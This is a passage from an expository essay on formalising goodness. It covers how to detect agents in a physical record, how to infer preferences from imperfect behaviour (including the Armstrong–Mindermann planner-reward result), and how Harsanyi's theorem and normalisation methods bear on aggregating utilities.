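M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g(y | x)

The odds in favour of "agent" can then never exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches. The value of c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, c would be close to zero, so no system could look much more like an agent than a device.

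In practice, we prefer "it wants to win" partly because the short direct rule is unusable. A brief program could in theory play perfect Go by checking every possible game, but it would never finish. Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes a program's running time, so that devices are penalized for planning. But their scheme still doesn't penalize agents for planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose weighting each goal by 2^(−2 × length) instead of 2^(−length), though nothing in the theory explains why the factor should be two.

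The gridworld experiments avoid all these problems because the devices there are too simple to plan and there are only four goals, and their clear results depend on those restrictions.

Another reply to the theorem is to restrict the allowed goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, favour sparse goals, which give rewards in only a few situations. A goal like the rock's depends on what happens at every step, so it isn't sparse. They measure how goal-directed a policy is by comparing how often two procedures would produce it. For example, one procedure picks a sparse goal at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other picks a policy at random.

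One study generated 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell policies that were solutions to some goal from random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. Goal-directed policies also tended to keep more states within reach.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly scores a policy against each utility function in a chosen class and takes the highest score. Adding functions to the class can therefore raise a policy's score but never lower it.

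Restricting the goals is reasonable, but someone has to choose the restriction, and the obvious choices, such as allowing only short or sparse goals, suit simple agents best. If people value many separate things, as the complexity of value thesis holds, then human goals are neither short nor sparse. A restriction tight enough to exclude the rock's goal could fit a chess program better than a person.

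### Looking inside the system

Another approach is to look at a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world.) An interpretation assigns each internal state m a belief ψ(m), a probability distribution over hidden facts. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the belief must change as Bayes' rule requires. The output in state m must also be the best action for someone who holds the belief ψ(m).

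One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and each input changes the number according to a fixed formula. This description treats the machine purely as a device, but the number also works as the probability that a hidden object is in the first of two conditions. For instance, input 1 changes the number from 0 to 0.25. In the corresponding problem, the object starts in the second condition and is then equally likely to be in either, but input 1 is three times as likely if the object is in the second. Bayes' rule therefore gives 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The machine's outputs also match the known best solution to the problem.

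This definition doesn't compare two mixtures, so it needs no prior over devices. The hidden object doesn't have to exist, because an agent can reason well from false beliefs. But the definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which no human achieves. Biehl and Virgo say they chose this requirement for precision, not for realism.

In another way, the requirement is too easy. If the imagined hidden world has only one possible condition, there is nothing to learn, so any machine passes the belief part of the test. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can attribute beliefs of this kind to any system that succeeds at a regulation task, although the beliefs may be trivial. They conclude that the observer imposes the beliefs from outside. So looking inside doesn't remove the need for a ranking, because someone still has to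 say which interpretations are too trivial to count.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

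Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, it will go left. It will also go left if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips the other way three times out of four.

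Experiments of this kind can also reveal the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that finds the decisions and goals in a system by changing one thing at a time. They prove the algorithm correct under five assumptions, including that every agent does the best it can in every situation. Real mice and people don't, so the proof doesn't cover them.

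The mouse has to be aware of the changes, but a formal definition should avoid words like "aware". Kenton and colleagues use repetition instead, so that each change stays in force over many trials and the experimenters measure the mouse's behaviour after it stabilises.

Kenton and colleagues find two problems with comparing descriptions, and adaptation solves both. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, describing it by a goal is no shorter than describing its behaviour directly. And a system that only happens to do the right thing, like the rock in the pipe, can look like an agent if we consider only what it actually does. Adaptation also gives us a reason to reject the trivial goal in the theorem, since a rock won't change its behaviour if we change its consequences.

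But the definition also gives surprising answers. A thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would carry on as before and make the room colder and colder. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally isn't. AlphaGo's policy network would then not be an agent, although Orseau and colleagues use it as a clear example of something that invites the intentional stance.

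This disagreement matters for a definition of goodness, which must specify whose preferences count. A moth that keeps flying into a lamp isn't adapting, though natural selection may eventually change its descendants. If we include the process that created the moth, we may find an agent, but that agent's goal will be closer to "leave many descendants" than to anything good for this moth.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

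The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues also needs someone to choose the variables, such as "position" and "cheese", and they note that its results depend on that choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every definition of agency will depend on choices like this. It starts from four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that applying each condition requires an arbitrary choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

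Having a goal isn't enough to distinguish agents from non-agents. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees seems to have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless. Adaptation doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on what kind of change counts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

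Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical, and they give neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame. Their examples show that some frames give different answers, but not that all frames are equally good. Velocity also depends on a frame, but this isn't a problem for physicists, because velocity is definite once they have chosen a frame, and an exact formula converts it to any other. Nobody has such a formula for agency. A weaker kind of objectivity would be enough if all sensible frames gave the same answer in the important cases. They probably do for a woman writing a letter, whether or not we count her glasses as part of her, but they don't for a thermostat.

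Others disagree about how much of a concession this is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. It instead sorts systems into three classes by how they process information, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. Membership in that class is only a necessary condition, so it could rule out some systems but couldn't establish that a system was an agent.

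*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection. If it takes an outside agent to separate a system from its surroundings, then something must separate that agent from its own surroundings, and so on forever. This is a good objection to a definition that relies on an observer's judgement, but it has less force if a mathematical rule selects the frame, because a rule doesn't have to be an agent.

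*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts this relativity and makes the choices part of the definition. The user specifies what counts as outside the system, which large-scale patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look, and how the system maintains itself. Something is an agent if it can stay within a set of safe states, holds together as an object for long enough, and has available actions that affect the outside. The definition is precise, but the user also chooses which states are "safe", which is close to choosing the agent's goal for it.

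Agency may be real even if it is relative to an observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, if it is useful or even indispensable to explain a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. We have similar reasons for believing in temperature, which no single particle has but which we can hardly do without when explaining why water boils. Unlike observer-relative agency, however, temperature doesn't depend on who measures it, since people who use different thermometers get the same reading.

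### Where the system ends

All of these methods begin after someone has found a candidate agent. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, and Biehl and Virgo also take the boundary as given. An unlabelled record of particles has no marked inputs or outputs, so someone must find them before applying any of these methods.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the boundary between him and the game is clear. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, and no screen or controller marks where she ends. Every real agent is like Emmy, but most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

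A human agent's boundary may extend beyond the skin. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that when someone explores a room with a stick, the stick can be part of what is doing the exploring. Abel and colleagues mention a similar ambiguity in a learning program. We could count its whole neural network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers of the network, and the best policy for the agent depends on which we choose. The boundary also may not enclose a single region. Demski and Garrabrant note that if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, one might regard itself as controlling both.

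Searching every possible boundary for agents would produce false positives, because 1,000 particles have 2^1000 subsets and some will seem to pursue a goal by coincidence. Penalizing each boundary by its description length corrects for this. An arbitrary subset takes about 1,000 bits to specify, and a penalty of that size cancels the advantage of having so many candidates. A boundary like "everything inside this closed surface" takes far fewer bits. The boundary must also enclose a pattern rather than a fixed list of particles, since people constantly replace their atoms by eating and breathing.

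Even with a good penalty, several overlapping candidates may qualify as agents. A person, her brain and the company she runs could all qualify, and her wish for higher profits would then be counted three times in the total. We could keep only the best-scoring candidate in each region, but that might mean counting a company and excluding its employees. Another option is to sum over all candidate structures without picking out agents.

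## Reading preferences off behaviour

Once somebody has found an agent in the record of a world, the next step is to work out what it wants. The most obvious evidence is its behaviour. Economists have a definition based on behaviour, called revealed preference, under which Ana prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when she could have had coffee. The definition doesn't involve thoughts or feelings, so it seems well suited to someone who starts with only moving matter.

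In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences entirely in terms of choices. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she ever chooses X from a menu that also contains Y. Her choices have to be consistent to give a sensible ranking. For example, if she picks X over Y from one menu, she must not pick Y over X from another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who breaks this rule without being confused. He stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. We could save the rule by saying that "tea with someone who offers cocaine" is a different option from plain tea. But if any difference between two occasions can make the options different, nobody can break the rule, and we can't use one choice to predict the next. We therefore have to decide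 which differences matter before we can infer preferences from choices.

### Mistakes, habits and changes of mind

People often choose things they don't want. A man who puts salt in his coffee because someone filled the sugar bowl with it doesn't prefer salty coffee. A woman who absent-mindedly drives to her old office doesn't want to go there. We recognise the first as a mistake and the second as a habit because we already have some idea of what these people believe and want, which is what we were trying to learn from their choices.

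Changes of mind cause a different problem. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Psychologists explain this by hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, the value of an apple d days away is proportional to 1/(1 + kd). With k = 2, one apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.67, while one apple in 50 days is worth 0.0099 and two in 51 days are worth 0.0194. If this person chooses again after 50 days, she will take the single apple. Her two choices conflict, and the record doesn't show which to respect.

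People also keep promises and follow traditions even when doing so leaves them worse off, so a choice doesn't always show what would make someone better off. And people have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

A common way to allow for mistakes is to treat them as random. In a model called Boltzmann rationality,

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(β · (R(tea) − R(coffee)))

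where R is the reward, a number for how much Ana wants each drink, and β is how reliably she chooses what she wants. If she takes tea three days out of four, then β times the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. That fits a β of 1 and a difference of 1.1, or a β of 10 and a difference of 0.11. It also fits a β of −1 and a difference of −1.1, in which case Ana prefers coffee and usually gets it wrong. Researchers exclude this last possibility by assuming that β is not negative. The assumption seems too obvious to mention, but no number of cups of tea could establish it.

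### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They split a person into two parts. The reward R represents what she wants, as a number for each action in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including her skills, biases and blunders. Together they produce her policy π:

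p(R) = π

An observer who knows π has to infer p and R from it. Suppose Ben always takes tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three pairs of p and R explain this.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Perverse: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

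Someone who wants to please Ben should give him tea if he is rational and coffee if he is perverse. If his planner ignores rewards, he could want anything, because even a reward of 1,000 for coffee wouldn't change what he does.

Watching Ben make other choices wouldn't help, because the perverse planner treats −R exactly as the rational planner treats R, so the two pairs give the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would ever do, but she still can't rule out any reward, since a planner that ignores rewards can produce any behaviour. McGregor and colleagues showed that every system behaves perfectly for some goal, and if the system may also be bad at pursuing its goal, its behaviour is compatible with any goal.

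Because of this ignorance, anyone trying to help could do badly. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why a simplicity prior doesn't select the true pair

A simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem, even though "Ben likes tea" sounds much simpler than "Ben hates tea and always does the opposite of what he wants". Turning one of these pairs into the other takes only two minus signs, so their lengths differ by a few bits at most. Which is shorter depends on the programming language, and more data can't correct this bias. The rational planner is shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list, and the perverse planner is shorter in a language with a command for finding the smallest.

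The indifferent planner is harder to dismiss. Any pair that explains a policy contains enough information to compute it, since we can just run the planner on the reward. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

where K is description length and c₁ is a small constant. In the other direction, we can turn a program for π into a planner p_π that ignores its input, and add a reward that is always zero:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂

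Together these show that the indifferent pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than any other pair, including the true one. The same is true of the pair that combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy.

The true pair therefore can't be much simpler than these rivals, and it may be far more complex. In the paper's 2018 published version, Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much she will pay for something. A true description of her would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to classify anchoring as a bias,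 but not her willingness to pay more for chocolate that tastes better. The policy includes all of this behaviour but doesn't identify which parts are biases. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the classification is extra information.

Mindermann and Armstrong call this last step a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. A long description can still be the shortest way to compute something long. If brains work by planning towards a reward, the shortest program for Ben's behaviour might contain his true planner and reward. The indifferent pair would then have to contain them too, and would be slightly longer. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where its conclusion would be wrong. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, and someone could always replace the laws with "these events happen", but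 nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless.

The objection shows only that the true pair might be among the simplest. Evolution may not have built anything like a single reward into the brain, in which case the shortest program wouldn't divide neatly into planner and reward. Even if the program did divide that way, the true pair and its perverse twin would still differ in complexity by only a few bits.

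### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out Ben's perverse planner. They are fairly hopeful that a few such assumptions and a lot of data would be enough. But observing behaviour can't supply the assumptions, so it is natural to look for other evidence.

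We could try to learn a person's preferences by looking at how they make decisions internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything except a pair of tens in Bob's hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he will. We could tell which by examining the program she uses to decide. If she wants the money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below half.

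This works only because the variables in the programs have names like "cards" and "chance of winning". A brain has no such labels, so someone has to work out which of its states represent the chance of winning, and which represent wanting to win. Looking inside could still rule out an indifferent planner by showing that Alice compares outcomes before she acts. But without a theory of which brain states are wants, it wouldn't settle whether a high number in the comparison stands for something she wants or something she is trying to avoid.

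We could also ask people what they want, but their answers are behaviour too. A perverse planner that makes Ben drink tea he hates could also make him say he loves it. To rely on the answers, we need to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. This is plausible, but people sometimes hide preferences that embarrass them, and the order of the questions can change their answers. The assumption is also easy to state in English, but a formal version would have to define honesty and specify when to believe what someone says over what she does.

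People constantly work out what their friends want, and they often agree about it. They must share some normative assumptions, so perhaps we could find these and write them down. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's attempt to build on how people think. Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", simple comparisons that someone makes within her own mental model of a situation, and gradually combines them into one utility function.

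In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact that the shared assumptions uncover. He compares this "preference stance" with Dennett's intentional stance, but we adopt Dennett's to predict what someone will do, and the preference stance to find out which preferences to satisfy. Evolution gave us machinery for empathy that makes one interpretation of other people feel obvious. The same machinery once made "Thor is angry" feel like a simple explanation of lightning, although a program for an angry god would be much longer than one for electromagnetism. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent AI without this machinery could predict us perfectly and "would not be wrong" if it decided that we are fully rational.

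A commenter on the post objects that we can also represent temperature by numbers that go down as things get hotter, but this doesn't make heat subjective. The commenter argues that the choice of numbers is part of the model, while liking one thing more than another is a real state of a person. Armstrong replies that a generic outside observer still wouldn't attribute any particular preferences to us, and that it is enough for us to have them by our own standards.

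Liking could be a real state of the brain despite the planner-and-reward result, which is only about what behaviour can establish. Two theories of Ben can agree about all his behaviour even though one of them is false. But the commenter doesn't define liking in terms of matter, and nobody has a test for it as clear as the one for temperature.

### Recent work on imperfect choosers

In practice, researchers make an assumption about the planner and see how much of the reward they can recover. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists do this. Its largest practical example comes from Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how drivers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. This is good evidence that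 assuming people are nearly rational can be useful when they are experienced and the choices are familiar, but it is weaker evidence for choices where people regularly go wrong.

Even if we know how an agent plans, its behaviour doesn't fully determine its reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. For example, we can add a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it without changing what the agent does. But the original and modified rewards may lead to different actions if the environment starts to work differently.

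Other work allows for specific kinds of imperfection:

- **Inattention.** Examining every option takes effort, so a sensible person will sometimes miss the best one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives inequalities that such a person's choices must satisfy. They give a range of possible utilities and costs of attention, not a single answer.
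- **Learning.** Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out which films she likes. If they assume only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, an observer can learn her favourite option but not how much she values the others. If they assume that her choices approach the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can recover much more.
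- **Misperception.** Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study someone choosing repeatedly between options that succeed or fail. Suppose she notices only 80% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes. Options that succeed 90% and 50% of the time will seem to her to succeed 73% and 45% of the time. She will then choose exactly like an unbiased person whose options really do succeed at those rates, so nobody can detect the bias from her choices alone.

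Biechy and colleagues also show that experiments can detect a different error, confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. But the test assumes that everyone wants to succeed, since someone who enjoyed failing would also keep choosing the option.

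Better models of error can improve predictions too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models that researchers had instructed to have certain priorities. Estimating the models' preferences and errors together predicted their choices better than assuming that they chose optimally given their instructions. This is a reason to reject the assumption of optimal choice, but we can't use predictive success to decide between two combinations of preferences and errors that predict the same choices.

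*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) takes the reverse approach, testing whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences the way a chosen model assumes. If they can, inference could be more accurate, but someone still has to choose the model.

### What preferences are about

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so a definition also has to specify what an outcome is. Economists usually take preferences to be about bundles of goods. But whether someone prefers a pile of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire or build a shelter, so most philosophers take preferences to be about propositions, such as "I am warm tonight".

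Defining preferences over arrangements of particles is precise, but people don't think of their children that way. A parent's utility function would have to contain a procedure for finding her children among the particles. It might also stop making sense if our theory of physics changed, like the goal of saving souls in Tegmark's example.

Experiences are closer to what people care about, but many people want their children to be safe even after their own death, when they will experience nothing. A parent also wants her child to be safe, not just to believe it. Everyday objects and events fit what people say they want much better, but they have vague boundaries, and someone has to identify them in a description of particles.

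Demski rejects the idea that preferences are a computable function of complete physical worlds. He gives the example of a button that is worth 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can't compute this utility, because if you never press the button, it always remains possible that you will press it on a later day.

But an agent can still calculate a sensible expectation without seeing the whole future. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. At the start, the expected utility is 0. After three days without a press, the probability of ever pressing it has fallen to 1/9, and the expected utility is 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9, or about −7.8.

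Demski therefore prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns values directly to events. The values only have to fit together:

U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E)

If a picnic is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and the chance of rain is 30%, then "a picnic" must be worth 7. Nobody has to describe a complete world to assign these values, and the descriptions can refer to tables and friends as legitimately as to quarks.

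One objection is that this isn't a case against utility functions in general, because a utility function can take descriptions of people and tables as its inputs. Physics can come in later as a more detailed account of how they behave. Demski answers that we can always add more detail to such a description, so there may be no complete worlds for the function to rank. Another objection is that the framework doesn't specify the language for describing events, or how values should change when someone acquires new concepts. It also doesn't always make the calculation possible. For example, if the time of pressing the button depends on when a randomly chosen program halts, no algorithm can compute the probability that someone will ever press it.

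Demski's approach is a more realistic picture of how people think. But it leaves a lot of work for someone who has only a record of particles, because they must still learn to recognise the event "Ana's child is safe" in that record.

### Actual and idealised preferences

Even if we knew exactly what someone wants, it might be wrong to give it to her. If she wants to drink from a glass because she doesn't know it contains poison, satisfying her preference will kill her. For this reason, few philosophers think a person's good consists in satisfying whatever preferences she has. Many look instead to her idealised preferences, those she would have if she were better informed and thought more carefully.

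The philosopher Richard Arneson defines these as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. This handles the poison example well, but it isn't a formal definition. "Calm" could perhaps be defined by heart rate and hormones. "Pertinent", "clearly" and "errors" are harder to define because they describe how someone *ought* to think, and a definition of goodness was supposed to avoid undefined words of that kind.

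Logic and probability theory define some reasoning errors exactly, but people disagree about others. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. We need a standard of good reasoning to say whether they had corrected an error or made one.

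Whether a choice is an error may also depend on what the person wants. Eating a third slice of cake is a lapse for someone who mainly wants to be healthy, but not for someone who mainly wants to enjoy the party. To remove a person's errors, we have to separate their planner from their reward, and we can't do that from their behaviour alone.

Idealising someone's preferences could also create new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the product. Deliberation might similarly persuade someone because it exhausts her or because of which facts come first. Calling one change "learning" and another "manipulation" requires a further judgement about how preferences ought to change.

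We could avoid all these words by specifying a procedure, such as simulating the person for 1,000 hours with a particular encyclopedia and recording what she then says she wants. This would be exact, but another encyclopedia or another 1,000 hours might give a different answer. A more cautious definition would use many such procedures and count only the preferences that appear in every result. It would depend less on any one choice, but it would leave many options unranked, and someone would still have to decide which procedures to include.

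## Deciding whose interests count and how much

Even if we had found every agent in the world and knew each one's utility function, we couldn't just add the functions together, because the unit of each agent's utility is arbitrary. A utility function u and its double, 2u, express the same preferences, but 2u gives them more weight in a sum, as Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. Choosing the unit for an agent's utility therefore means choosing how much that agent counts.

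### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a ranking of outcomes for a group must add up the members' utilities if it meets a few plausible conditions. The version that Karni and Weymark (2024) give in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* is about lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and has four conditions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They are complete and transitive. They are also continuous, so no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Finally, they satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of the two is better.
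- The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, the group ranks it at least as high, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group ranks it higher. This is called the Pareto condition.
- For each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not.

It follows that the group's ranking maximises

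V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where the u's are the members' utility functions, c is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking, and the w's are positive weights. Once we have chosen a scale for each function, there is only one set of weights that fits a given ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from with an example in which two people, Ana and Ben, each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ana's utility for an apple is a, and Ben's for a strawberry is s. On the group's scale, giving each of them a banana is worth 1 and giving each a coconut is worth 0. We want to find x, the value on that scale of giving Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry.

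Two lotteries use a fair coin to give fruit to Ana and Ben. In the first, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good by the Pareto condition.

The lottery that gives them both good fruit or both coconuts is worth x/2. To value the other, let w be the group's value for "Ana gets a banana, Ben a coconut", and v its value for the reverse. When Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, the group's ranking has to follow Ana's, and for her an apple is as good as a chance a of a banana. So "apple for Ana, coconut for Ben" is worth aw. By the same reasoning, "coconut for Ana, strawberry for Ben" is worth sv. Therefore x/2 = (aw + sv)/2, and

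x = aw + sv

The weights w and v came from the group's own ranking, and the proof doesn't determine what they should be, except that they are positive and add up to 1 (since two bananas are worth 1). They could both be 0.5, but a ranking with weights of 0.99 for Ana and 0.01 for Ben also meets every condition.

Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts the conditions must act *as if* they could compare different people's gains and losses. That seems right, but it doesn't help us make the comparisons. We could work out the weights from a ranking for the group, but that ranking is what we are trying to define.

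### Objections to the conditions

The independence axiom conflicts with a common idea about fairness. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to a single indivisible cake, many people think that tossing a coin for it is better than simply giving it to either of them. An expected-utility maximiser can't agree, because a lottery's value is an average of the values of its outcomes, which can't be higher than all of them. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. One reply is that "Ana gets the cake after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ana gets the cake through favouritism". But if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, the axiom no longer rules anything out. The rule about consistent choices had the same problem once tea with a cocaine dealer counted as a different option from tea.

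Requiring a group to maximise expected utility also has practical problems. Suppose the cake can be cut, and Ana's and Ben's utilities are each proportional to their share. Unless their weights exactly balance, maximising the weighted sum gives one of them the whole cake. If the weights balance, every division is equally good, and the slightest outside incentive could determine which one is chosen. They could toss a coin to choose whose utility to maximise, but the loser would then have a reason to back out. Each could also gain by exaggerating how much they like cake. They might do better with a procedure such as "one cuts, the other chooses", which works even if they don't trust each other.

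Defenders can reply that if lotteries are allowed, any deal that fails to maximise some weighted sum leaves both parties worse off than they could have been. The example also depends on a tenth slice being worth as much as the first. If extra slices matter less and less, a weighted sum will usually divide the cake. The objection about fairness applies both to people making a deal and to someone judging a world from a complete record of it. The problems of trust and lying are serious for the people making a deal, but less so for the judge, who doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

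Other critics reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0 if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails, while the alternative gives each of them 4.9 for certain. Both prefer the toss, because its expected utility is 5 for each, so the Pareto condition favours it too. But the toss always leaves one of them with 0, and someone who cares about equality may prefer the certain 4.9 each. Disagreements about probabilities cause a further problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by the philosophers MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that if people have coherent preferences but assign different probabilities to events, a group's preferences can't both be coherent and satisfy the Pareto condition.

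The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because utilities measured from choices among gambles may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that if it is right for people to be cautious in gambles over their own well-being, then adding up their utilities gives priority to people who have less.

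### Two ways to set the scale

One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is range normalisation, which gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Another is variance normalisation, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The two methods can give different results, even with two people and four options.

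| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them, and B wins. The standard deviation is 0.421 for person 1's utilities and 0.5 for person 2's. Dividing by these numbers turns a utility of 1 into 2.38 for person 1 but only 2 for person 2, and A wins. Person 1 gets more influence because three of the four options are nearly the same to them, so their original utilities are less spread out.

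Karni and Weymark defend range normalisation with an axiom of impartiality. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the equivalent change in the probability of getting that person's best outcome instead of their worst. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom counts the lotteries as equally good. Adding this axiom to Harsanyi's conditions makes all the weights equal on the 0-to-1 scale. They acknowledge that the measure itself is a normative judgement, which treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

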